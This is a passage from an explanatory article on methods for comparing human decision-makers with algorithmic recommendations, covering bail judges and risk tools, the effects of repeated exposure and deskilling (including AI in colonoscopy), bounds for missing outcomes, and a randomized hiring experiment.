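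In this city, unlike the invented court, it makes little difference on average whether judges are compared with the algorithm as issued or with the moved cut-off. The tool's recommendations would have released 84.5 percent of defendants, and the judges released 83 percent. If the estimates are right, the misconduct rate would have been 13.8 percent under the tool as issued, compared with 15.9 percent under the judges. The tool would then have done better on both releases and misconduct, so the average judge does worse whatever the loss ratio. The choice of comparison matters much more for individual judges, whose release rates range from just above 70 percent to over 95 percent.

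Angelova and colleagues warn that most estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rely on, so they are more confident that 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm than about which judges those were. To study the differences, they divide the judges into two groups, but the "high-skill" group includes anyone with less than a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm, even a judge with an 80 percent probability. Still, this group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above it. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information in the score in much the same way. They seem to differ in how they used the rest of the report. For instance, the weaker group gave more weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

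### Does the line reach the right place?

The whole comparison depends on the height of the line plotting misconduct against release rate at 100 percent release, where there are few judges. Normally one would expect the line to slope upward, because a judge who releases more people has to release riskier ones. Among these judges it is roughly flat, and the more lenient ones have no more misconduct among the people they release than the stricter ones do. Angelova and colleagues take this as a sign that judges differ in skill. But if the lenient judges are also more skilled, their good results could make the line too low at 100 percent, which would make the algorithm look better than it is.

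For all defendants together, the line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent. This is lower than the 15.9 percent among the people the judges actually released, which implies that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate. It also implies that only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The researchers' alternative method, which relies more on the judges closest to 100 percent, gives 13.5 percent for everyone and so only about 2 percent for the jailed. It is hard to believe that judges jailed the safest defendants. However, the implied rates for the jailed are very sensitive to errors in the overall rate. Changing the 14.7 percent by one percentage point, which is its standard error, moves the 9 percent by about six points.

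The researchers also compare each judge with a policy that releases the same number of people at random. Their results comparing judges with the algorithm hold up better than those comparing judges with random release.

| Method or outcome | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| More weight on judges near 100 percent release | 98% | 92% |
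| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its social cost | 91% | 80% |

The middle column stays between 76 and 98 percent, while the last column runs from 20 to 92. The claim that most of these judges would do better by flipping a coin gets most of the attention, but it is much weaker than the claim that they do worse than the algorithm. The coin-flip claim depends on the misconduct rate of everyone in the city, including high-scoring people whom few judges release. The comparison with the algorithm depends more on people with low scores, and the researchers generally find at least one judge who released all of them. When they extend the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and assume first the best and then the worst about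 everyone beyond that point, between 87 and 90 percent of judges still do worse than the algorithm.

### Do judges want what the study measures?

Calling a judge with a high misconduct rate unskilled assumes that the judge was trying to keep misconduct low. The law in this city supports that assumption, because it lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. The assumption is harder to make about sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims. *Man and machine* describes a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac in which a defendant's age, marital status and job predicted departures from the algorithm, mostly toward leniency. A judge who is lenient with a young parent may have predicted the risk accurately but given weight to another aim.

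Judges may have other aims, regardless of what the law permits. The table above tests one possibility, that they care more about violence than about missed court dates, and this doesn't explain why they did worse than the algorithm. Racial fairness doesn't explain it either. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. The researchers repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge who did worse overall only because they favored one of these groups should have done better when compared with the algorithm within that group.

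Fear of blame is harder to rule out. An earlier version of the paper by Albright suggests that lenient recommendations work partly by protecting judges from blame if a released defendant is later arrested for violence. If so, judges care about how a mistake would look as well as how likely it is. Angelova and colleagues found that after judges in the weaker group heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger group's release rate did not change. The researchers interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event, which is plausible, but a judge who suddenly feared blame might also release fewer defendants without thinking them any riskier.

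If judges do have such aims, ΔM still measures how far their decisions fall short of what the law requires. But it no longer measures their skill, and training them to predict better might not reduce it.

### Whose release rate?

The same-rate comparison sets a separate algorithmic cut-off for each judge, strict for one who releases 72 percent of defendants and lenient for one who releases 95 percent. No court would replace its judges with that arrangement, under which two people with the same score could get different decisions depending on which judge's cut-off applied. The 2.4 points are an average over 62 hypothetical policies. They are good evidence of how well judges rank defendants, but not a forecast of what a single automatic rule would do.

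Holding the judge's release rate fixed is also strange, because the algorithm affects that rate. In Albright's natural experiment, a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. A judge who releases 80 percent of defendants with this tool might release a different share without it, or with a different cut-off.

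Money bail also affects the release rate. The study counts defendants as released if they paid their bail and as detained if they couldn't, and 82 percent of the people freed by lenient overrides had money bail. Some of what looks like a judge's choice about whom to release therefore depended on who could pay. The weaker judges set money bail more often and performed particularly badly in those cases, so part of their shortfall may come from misjudging what people could afford, information the report did not include.

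Holding the release rate fixed makes more sense when something outside the judge's control determines it. If the jail has 250 places and is always full, the choice of policy affects only which 250 people are jailed.

Angelova and colleagues mention an alternative in which each judge could choose a new release rate for the algorithm to apply. In the invented court, a judge with ℓ = 1 who had been releasing 750 people would tell the algorithm to release 810. A judge who thought misconduct five times as bad as a needless detention would not release even the extra 50 people, whose 20 percent risk is above that judge's limit of one in six. A researcher would need to know each judge's loss ratio to run this comparison, and the same-rate comparison was designed to avoid that requirement.

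## What "human alone" means: before, without or after the algorithm

The human-alone policy is as ambiguous as the algorithm-alone policy. In the invented court, the same judges make 261 errors when they hear the same 1,000 people without a recommendation, but that number may depend on what the judges are used to. The symbol D(0) covers three situations. In the first, the judges have never worked with an algorithm. In the second, they see its recommendations every week but lack one for this case, because the system is down or an experiment is hiding it. In the third, the court has withdrawn the tool after ten years.

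Each baseline suits a different decision. A court considering its first algorithm should compare judges who use one with judges who never have. A court that already has an algorithm, and might hide its recommendation in certain kinds of case, needs to know how judges who normally see the recommendation decide without it. A court about to cancel its contract needs to know how judges perform after losing the tool, and whether they readjust over the following months. Data on judges who have never used an algorithm can be hard to find. In Kentucky, which has used algorithms for decades, probably few sitting judges have worked without one.

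### Four effects of repeated use

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that distinguish these situations. Here, V(past, now) is the average outcome of people's decisions at a given time, with higher values better. "Past" is 1 if they had the algorithm's help in every earlier case and 0 if they had it in none. "Now" is 1 if they have help in the present case and 0 if they don't.

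| Effect | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Global | always having help with never having it | V(1,1) − V(0,0) |
| Immediate | having help for the first time with never having it | V(0,1) − V(0,0) |
| Habituation | having help when used to it with having it for the first time | V(1,1) − V(0,1) |
| Skilling | losing help after always having it with never having it | V(1,0) − V(0,0) |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because V(0,1) cancels:

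V(1,1) − V(0,0) = [V(0,1) − V(0,0)] + [V(1,1) − V(0,1)].

The skilling effect refers to the first case handled without help, so it does not distinguish a one-day outage from the first day after a permanent withdrawal. A researcher would need further comparisons to study later months.

The effects can go in different directions. For example, suppose the judges in the invented court have used the tool for years, so 235 and 261 are both figures for judges accustomed to it. Suppose also that the same judges would have made 230 errors if they had never had the tool, and 220 when they first received it.

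| Errors per 1,000 cases | No recommendation now | Recommendation now |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who never had it before | 230 | 220 |
| Judges who always had it before | 261 | 235 |

If each avoided error counts as a gain of 1, the immediate effect is 230 − 220 = 10. The habituation effect is 220 − 235 = −15, perhaps because the judges now read the files less closely. The global effect is 10 − 15 = −5, so the tool helped at first, but the court is now slightly worse off than if it had never adopted it. The skilling effect is 230 − 261 = −31.

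If the court briefly hid the recommendation in a random selection of cases, it would find that showing it prevents 261 − 235 = 26 errors per 1,000. This is the correct effect for judges with these habits, and it equals the global effect minus the skilling effect, or −5 − (−31) = 26. The court should not have bought the tool, because it led to 5 more errors per 1,000 than before, but switching it off tomorrow would add 26. If the judges were instead new to the tool, and made 261 errors per 1,000 without it and 235 with it, the difference of 26 would be the immediate effect and would not include any loss of skill.

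Knowing the separate effects also helps in choosing a remedy. When a tool is harmful at first and helpful later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest practice sessions before people use it on real cases, or a display that is easier to learn. When the benefit fades, people may be deferring too readily, or they may have grown tired of the tool and begun to ignore it. The four effects alone don't show which explanation is right, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the people involved.

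A benefit can also fade for reasons unrelated to habit, such as a change in the kinds of defendants who come to court. The change in the global effect since the first case equals the change in the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. If a tool helps newcomers less now than it helped newcomers a year ago, the cause is something other than repeated use.

### Randomizing case by case

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least one person used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6 percent) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lasted after its removal. The count may not be exact, because an AI research tool first classified the trials and Wang then checked the results, changing 36 of the entries on this question.

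In 52 of the trials, researchers randomized individual decisions, so the same person could have the algorithm's help in one case and not in the next. This keeps the two sets of cases similar, but the person carries habits from one set into the other. Someone who has had help in half of all earlier cases is somewhere between a newcomer and a full-time user.

Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for a simple model of growing deference. A person agrees with the algorithm more often when its recommendation is visible, and more often still after seeing many recommendations. Let p be the share of cases with help, μ the share of recommendations that are correct, and β the extra probability of agreement that comes from constant exposure. In a long trial, the estimated global effect is off by

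−(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β.

With p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, that is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06. The trial understates the tool's effect on accuracy by 6 percentage points, because people who get help half the time develop only half the habit of deferring. Deference improves accuracy here because, in the model, people are as likely to agree with a wrong recommendation as with a right one, and the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time. Deference might not help people who are good at spotting the algorithm's mistakes.

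The trial also understates the algorithm's value if people gradually learn when to trust it. If they instead trust it less each time they see it make a mistake, the trial overstates its value, because they see fewer mistakes when they handle some cases without it. A researcher who doesn't know which habit will develop can't tell in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low. All three models also assume that the skilling effect is zero. If using the algorithm makes people worse at working without it, they will do badly on the unaided cases in the trial, which makes the algorithm look better.

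In the Wisconsin bail experiment, the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others, so seeing it in one case could have affected later decisions made without it. According to Wang and Baiocchi, Imai and colleagues had earlier tested whether one case affected later ones and found no effect, but acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect one. Strictly, the experiment's results describe only a judge who sees the recommendation in some cases.

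Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing people instead of cases. Some people would always have the algorithm's help, some would never have it, and others would start or stop at staggered dates. On any date, comparing people who have just started with people who have never had help gives the immediate effect. Comparing people who have just stopped with those who have never had help gives the skilling effect. Few courts could run such an experiment on their own, because it needs many decision-makers. In simulations of growing deference, the design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization only with at least about 175 decision-makers when β was 0.2, and about 3,700 when it was 0.05. The median trial in the review had 89, and the bail study by Angelova and colleagues covered 62 judges.

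### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then turned on or off automatically depending on the date, as part of a randomized trial. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for almost 28 years on average.

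The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center, when doctors were getting used to the system. The outcome is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | With at least one found |
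|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | none | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After introduction | off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a real difference.

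The last two rows suggest that AI raises detection by about 3 points. But doctors using AI found adenomas about 3 points less often than the same group had before AI was introduced (first row). Budzyń and colleagues argue that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because doctors in the unaided group had also been using AI and may have lost some of their skill. They cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials that found a benefit of 8.1 points. Their own figures can't settle the matter, because neither 3-point difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

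The 6-point fall has other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. The paper attributes the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening program, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill within three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The detection rate fell most at the two centers where it had started highest, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

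The right comparison depends on whether workload or lost skill caused the fall. Doctors with and without AI worked in the same busy months, so if workload caused all of it, the 28.4 percent is an unfair standard for either group, and AI probably helped by about 3 points. If lost skill caused it, the 28.4 percent shows what these doctors could have kept achieving without AI, and introducing AI did harm. The study can't show which explanation is right, because no comparable doctors went without AI throughout. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe it as hypothesis-generating and call for more rigorous trials.

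In one of those letters, published under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but object to treating it as a reason to retreat from AI. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practice that part less and attend to other parts, a shift they call skill reallocation. On this view, a low unaided score matters mainly when the AI is missing or wrong, and hospitals should schedule regular work with the AI switched off. This view is reasonable if doctors using AI do better than they did before it was introduced, but in these data they did not.

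*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

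| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after withdrawal differed significantly from its rate before AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Reliance on AI might weaken doctors' unaided work while the AI remains available, but this effect might fade after it is withdrawn.

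The trial is weak evidence that doctors keep their skill when a hospital withdraws AI. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and a few of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that phase. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may have given it little attention and not come to rely on it much. The trial also used a different AI system and a different measure of detection.

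### Withholding the score, the recommendation or both

Even when the judges' history is specified, "without the algorithm" could mean that they see nothing from it, or that they see the risk score but no recommendation. Suppose judges in the invented court would make 250 errors if they saw only the score. Showing both prevents 26 errors, of which the score would then account for 11 and the recommendation for 15. A court that already gives judges the score could therefore prevent only 15 more errors by adding the recommendation.

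Judges in Kentucky could already learn a defendant's risk level before a law of June 2011 added recommendations, and the law added them only for low- and moderate-risk cases. This allowed Albright to study the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the risk level. In about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a base of 31 percent.

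Part of this increase may have come from the risk levels, because the law also required judges to consider them, which had been optional. To estimate how often judges already did so, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump in leniency there implies that judges were using the levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright arrives at the 30 to 40 percent mentioned earlier as the effect of the recommendation alone in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

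Albright's model shows how protection from blame could change the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level. If this recommendation had worked only by informing judges about risk, it should have had almost no effect on them. In the model, a judge compares the expected loss from a release that goes wrong, which comes from blame, with the expected loss from jailing someone. Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct if released, and a 50 percent chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. If the judge assigns a loss of 10 to a visible mistake and 3 to a detention, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for release and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation lets the legislature take some of the blame and the loss from a mistake falls to 6, the expected loss for release falls to 1.2, and the judge chooses release even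 though the estimated risk is still 20 percent.

Leniency also rose by about 15 points among people charged with misdemeanors who had none of the listed risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without an algorithm. This is good evidence against the information theory, but it is also consistent with explanations other than blame. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, and although a few words on the phone were enough, some may have followed it to save the trouble. Others may have taken the law as an instruction about how lenient to be.

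On any of these accounts, hiding a recommendation can change both how many people judges release and how well they distinguish defendants by risk. Albright's results show how the number of lenient decisions changed, but not whether the additional ones were mistakes.

Albright also cites Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which stopped giving its officers release recommendations. Release rates then fell by 50 percent. But the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the end of the recommendations alone.

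## Why the comparison with the algorithm depends on the cases humans decided differently

In the invented court, judges who see the recommendation make 20 fewer errors than the algorithm as issued would make alone. That difference comes entirely from the 250 cases in which the judges overrode the recommendation. The other 750 defendants would get the same decision under either policy, so they don't affect the comparison, however they behaved.

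### Agreement cancels out

Let C(d) be the loss in one case when the decision is d. Releasing a defendant costs 1 if misconduct follows and nothing otherwise, so C(0) = Y(0). Detaining a defendant costs ℓ if that person would have behaved, so C(1) = ℓ × (1 − Y(0)). The gap in expected loss between the algorithm and the judges is the average, over all cases, of

C(A) − C(D(1)).

Whenever the judge follows the recommendation, A and D(1) are the same decision and the two terms cancel. Only the overrides remain:

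R(A) − R(D(1)) = Pr(A ≠ D(1)) × [average of C(A) − C(D(1)) among the overridden cases].

The judges override 25 percent of recommendations and make 0.08 fewer errors per overridden case than the algorithm would. Across all cases, they make 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02 fewer errors per defendant, or 20 fewer per 1,000 defendants.

| Group | People | Errors, algorithm alone | Errors, judges | Avoided by the judges |
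|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 600 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Harsh override | 100 | 30 | 70 | −40 |
| Lenient override | 150 | 105 | 45 | 60 |
| Both detain | 150 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 255 | 235 | 20 |

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) makes the same point about two ways of choosing job applicants. Applicants whom both methods would accept, or both would reject, don't affect which method is better.

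Under the formula, the override rate also limits how much overrides can change the error count. With ℓ = 1, each override avoids or adds at most one error, so 250 overrides can change the total by at most 250. If judges override 2 percent of recommendations, their overrides can raise or lower the error count by at most 2 per 100 recommendations.

### One route to the outcome

The cancellation works only if the choice of policy affects the defendant's behavior solely through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues write the outcome as Y(z, d), where z is whether the judge saw the recommendation and d is the decision, and they assume that z makes no difference once d is fixed. Their experiment was single-blind, so defendants did not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation.

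Comparing judges with the algorithm alone requires a stronger version of this assumption, because one of the policies has no judge. Suppose that 10 of the 600 people whom both the judges and the algorithm would release stay out of trouble only because a judge spoke to them sternly. Automatic release would then lead to 70 failures in this group instead of 60. The judges' advantage would be 30 errors, 10 of which would come from cases without an override.

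Treating decisions as a choice between two options can also hide disagreements. In the Wisconsin county that Ben-Michael and colleagues studied, judges could order defendants to be monitored, take drug tests or stay away from someone, and the analysis leaves these orders out. If a judge releases a defendant with monitoring and the algorithm would have released the same defendant without it, the analysis counts this as agreement even though the decisions differ. A researcher could treat the two kinds of release as different decisions, but this would create more disagreement cases and more missing outcomes.

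The formula also assumes that the decision about one person does not affect another's outcome. Cowgill notes that this assumption can fail for job applicants. If a firm has a fixed number of jobs, accepting one more applicant may shut out someone whom both methods would have chosen.

### What the court's files can show

Suppose the court's administrator tries to work out the judges' advantage from the files, which have no outcome for anyone in jail.

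| Group | People | Misconduct | No misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Lenient override | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| Harsh override | 100 | ? | ? |
| Both detain | 150 | ? | ? |

Outcomes are missing for 250 people, but 150 of them are in the last row, where the losses cancel. An administrator who overlooked this would get a much wider range for the difference in losses. The judges' total loss could be from 105, if everyone in jail would have committed misconduct, to 355, if no one would have. The algorithm's could be from 165 to 415. Subtracting the judges' range from the algorithm's gives −190 to +310, but neither extreme is possible because each would require the same 150 people to behave well in one calculation and badly in the other.

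The lenient overrides present no difficulty. They spared 105 people a needless detention and led to 45 releases that ended in misconduct, so they avoided a net 60 errors. For the harsh overrides, let h be the number of the 100 jailed people who would have committed misconduct. Jailing each of these h people avoided an error, and jailing each of the other 100 − h caused one. The judges' advantage is therefore

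60 + h − (100 − h) = 2h − 40.

If h is 0, the judges made 40 more errors than the algorithm would have. If h is 100, they made 160 fewer. These are the *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with the files. The true value of h is 30, so the judges made 20 fewer errors, but we can't determine this from the files.

The width of the range is (1 + ℓ) times the number of harsh overrides, here 2 × 100 = 200, and doesn't depend on the number of lenient overrides. If the judges had made the same lenient overrides but only 10 harsh ones, the range would run from +50 to +70, and the administrator would know that the judges did better. Court records are therefore much more useful for comparing judges with a stricter algorithm than with a more lenient one. The files show exactly how the judges compare with a rule that jails everyone. Their 750 releases avoid 645 needless detentions and lead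 to 105 failures, for a net gain of 540. If the rule released everyone instead, all 250 detentions would count as harsh overrides, and the range would be 500 wide.

### Filling the gap with a guess

Replacing the question marks with a rate from similar people can give the wrong answer. Among the 600 defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and the judges released, 10 percent committed misconduct. If the same rate applied to the 100 whom the judges jailed despite that recommendation, h would be 10 and the judges' advantage would be 2 × 10 − 40 = −20. The administrator would conclude that the judges had made things worse, when they had avoided 20 errors.

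This method assumes that judges learn nothing useful from the file or the hearing, since it assigns the people they jailed the same risk as the people they released. But the comparison is meant in large part to test whether judges know something the algorithm doesn't. With ℓ = 1, the method will rate harsh overrides as worse than the algorithm's recommendations in any court where fewer than half of the followed releases end in misconduct, however good the judges are. Matching defendants on age, charge and score would help only to the extent that the judges relied on those facts. Angelova and colleagues' extrapolation across judges avoids this assumption but needs others.

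A more useful number is the *break-even rate*, the misconduct rate among the jailed at which the two policies tie. Setting 2h − 40 to zero gives h = 20, or 20 percent. The administrator can then ask whether the people the judges jailed were at least twice as risky as those they released on the same recommendation, which is easier to argue about than a range from −40 to +160. Assuming only that the jailed were no less risky than the released would raise the lower bound from −40 to −20.

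The break-even rate depends on the loss ratio. In general, the lenient overrides avoid a loss of 105ℓ − 45 and the harsh ones avoid h − ℓ(100 − h), which together make

5ℓ − 45 + (1 + ℓ)h.

| Loss ratio ℓ | Lowest possible advantage | Highest possible advantage | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −42.5 | +107.5 | 28% |
| 1 | −40 | +160 | 20% |
| 2 | −35 | +265 | 12% |
| 10 | +5 | +1,105 | none |

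A high weight on needless detention can favor the judges, even though they jail some people the algorithm would release. Their lenient overrides are known to have prevented 105 needless detentions, and their harsh overrides caused at most 100. Anyone who sets ℓ above 9 can therefore prefer the judges without knowing any of the missing outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues use bounds in this way, repeating a statistical test for loss ratios from 0.01 to 100 to find which ratios favor people, which favor the algorithm, and which are inconclusive.

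### Showing the recommendation at random

The court can list its overrides, because A and D(1) are both on file, but it can't list the cases in which seeing the recommendation changed the decision, because no case has both a D(1) and a D(0). A randomized experiment can still give an exact comparison of errors between judges who see the recommendation and judges who don't, as the earlier calculation of 26 fewer errors showed. That calculation worked because both groups of cases contained the same number of people who would behave if released, so each additional one released meant one fewer needless detention. The first theorem in Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper generalizes this result.

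With Z = 1 for cases in which the judge saw the recommendation and Z = 0 for the others, the theorem states that R(D(1)) − R(D(0)) equals

[Pr(misconduct, free | Z = 1) − Pr(misconduct, free | Z = 0)] − ℓ × [Pr(no misconduct, free | Z = 1) − Pr(no misconduct, free | Z = 0)].

In the example, this is (0.105 − 0.118) − (0.645 − 0.632) = −0.026.

Another way to compare the groups is to score each case. A release that ends in misconduct scores +1, a release that goes well scores −ℓ, and a detention scores 0 whatever the defendant would have done. A group's average score is not its expected loss and means nothing alone, but the difference between the groups' average scores equals the difference in their expected losses. The score per 1,000 defendants is 105 − 645 = −540 for judges who see the recommendation and 118 − 632 = −514 for judges who don't, a difference of 26.

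The theorem holds however judges decide, even if they rely on information that no researcher has. It requires the one-route condition, and showing the recommendation in one case must not affect decisions in others. It also holds outside an experiment if, among cases with the same recorded facts, it was effectively random which ones had the recommendation shown.

When one of the policies is the algorithm alone, the same score depends on outcomes missing from the files. The algorithm would release 700 people, including 100 whom the judges jailed and whose outcomes are therefore unknown. Its score is (60 + h) − (540 + 100 − h) = 2h − 580. Subtracting the judges' −540 gives 2h − 40, the same expression as before, and h is still unknown. A third group of cases, in which the recommendation took effect automatically, would supply the missing outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that their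 method can include such a group, but a court can't create one where the law requires a human decision.

### How the second group narrows the bounds

The experiment still helps with the comparison to the algorithm alone, because the two groups of judges release somewhat different people. Suppose that in the invented court each group of judges handles 1,000 defendants, and the algorithm recommends releasing 700 of each 1,000.

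Judges who saw the recommendation released 600 of their 700 people, and 60 of those released committed misconduct while 540 did not. Judges who did not see it released 620 of their 700, and 66 of those released committed misconduct while 554 did not. Since the two sets of 700 are alike, each contains at least 66 people who would commit misconduct if released and at least 554 who would not. The number in each set who would commit misconduct therefore lies between 66 and 700 − 554 = 146.

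In the group whose judges saw the recommendation, 60 of these people are already on record, so the number among the 100 harsh overrides lies between 66 − 60 = 6 and 146 − 60 = 86. Putting these limits into 2h − 40 gives

2 × 6 − 40 = −28 and 2 × 86 − 40 = +132.

The range shrinks from 200 errors to 160. Ben-Michael and colleagues' third theorem gives the general form of these bounds and proves that they are *sharp*, meaning that no one can narrow them without more data or more assumptions. Their formula calculates the bounds separately for each kind of defendant and then averages them. This can tighten the range because, for example, the decisions of unaided judges may reveal more about young defendants, and those of judges who see the recommendation may reveal more about older ones.

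How much the second group helps depends on how differently its judges behave. If they had released exactly the same kinds of people, it would have added nothing, and if they had released all 700, it would have settled the question.

The same method puts the algorithm's errors minus those of unaided judges between −54 and +106, and the true difference is −6. Both ends of this range are 26 lower than in the range for judges who see the recommendation, because the experiment shows that unaided judges make exactly 26 more errors than they do. Knowing how the algorithm compares with one group of judges would therefore be enough to work out how it compares with the other.

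Ben-Michael and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which a court would follow the algorithm in place of an unaided judge only in kinds of case where the algorithm would make fewer errors even under the least favorable assumption about the missing outcomes. For the invented court as a whole, the algorithm might make up to 106 more errors than unaided judges, so the judges would keep making the decisions. But a court that started from the algorithm, and held the judges to the same standard, would keep the algorithm, because it might make 54 fewer errors. The range is so wide that the starting point determines the result. The caution is defensible when the starting point is how the court already works, since changing an institution has drawbacks of its own, but it doesn't show that the judges are better.

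The bounds apply to any rule whose decision someone can calculate for every case, including rules the court never used. Ben-Michael and colleagues use them to compare the Wisconsin judge with a large language model that was not part of the experiment. In a real study, sampling error would widen all these ranges.

### When the outcome comes out anyway

In some work, the outcome becomes known whatever anyone decides. A meteorologist who overrules a computer's forecast of rain can see the next day which forecast was right. The researcher can then score both forecasts on every disagreement and needs no bounds. The laboratory experiments described earlier have the same advantage.

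This approach assumes that the decision changes neither the outcome nor the chance of recording it, which can be false even when it seems safe to assume. If a shop manager overrules a sales forecast, orders 50 coats instead of 80, and sells all 50, the shop can't tell from its sales records whether it could have sold 80.

### Settling disagreements at random

An organization can also collect the missing outcomes deliberately. Cowgill's paper reports an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. Normally a human screener read each application and decided whom to interview. An algorithm trained on past applications scored about 40,000 new ones and approved any candidate whose estimated chance of a job offer was at least 10 percent. About 800 candidates qualified over roughly a year.

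For each of these 800, the company in effect tossed a coin. Half went straight to an interview, and the rest went to the human screeners as usual. The interviewers did not know how any candidate had reached them. In the half that went to screeners, about 50 percent got an interview. In the other half, the coin toss added another 30 percent, candidates whom the algorithm approved and the screeners would have rejected. (Most of the remaining 20 percent had withdrawn, usually to take another job.)

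We can calculate the pass rate for that 30 percent without knowing which candidates they are. Suppose each half had 400 candidates. The screeners' half would produce 200 interviews and the automatic half 320. If the automatic half produced 44 more job offers, those offers must have come from the extra 120 interviews. The pass rate would then be 44/120, or about 37 percent, which is the rate Cowgill reports for these candidates. About 87 percent of those who received an offer accepted it.

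These candidates correspond to the harsh overrides in the bail example, where a human turns down someone the algorithm would accept. The company did not need to randomize the opposite disagreements, because it already interviewed candidates whom only the screeners liked and so had a record of them.

The calculation assumes that the coin toss affects job offers only by producing an interview, which is why the interviewers could not know about it. It also assumes that the toss never deprives anyone of an interview, and that candidates do not compete for a fixed number of jobs. The last assumption held here because the company made an offer to everyone who passed.

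A 37 percent pass rate alone does not show that the algorithm was right about these candidates, because the other 63 percent of the extra interviews were wasted. Interviewing them is worthwhile only if missing a good engineer is more than 0.63/0.37, or about 1.7, times as bad as wasting an interview. A company short of engineers would surely put that ratio far higher. Comparing the two methods at the same number of interviews also requires the pass rate of candidates whom only the humans chose. The draft's introduction instead reports that the algorithm's extra candidates were 14 percent more likely to pass than candidates whom both chose, and its results section has only a placeholder for the comparison with the humans' extra candidates.

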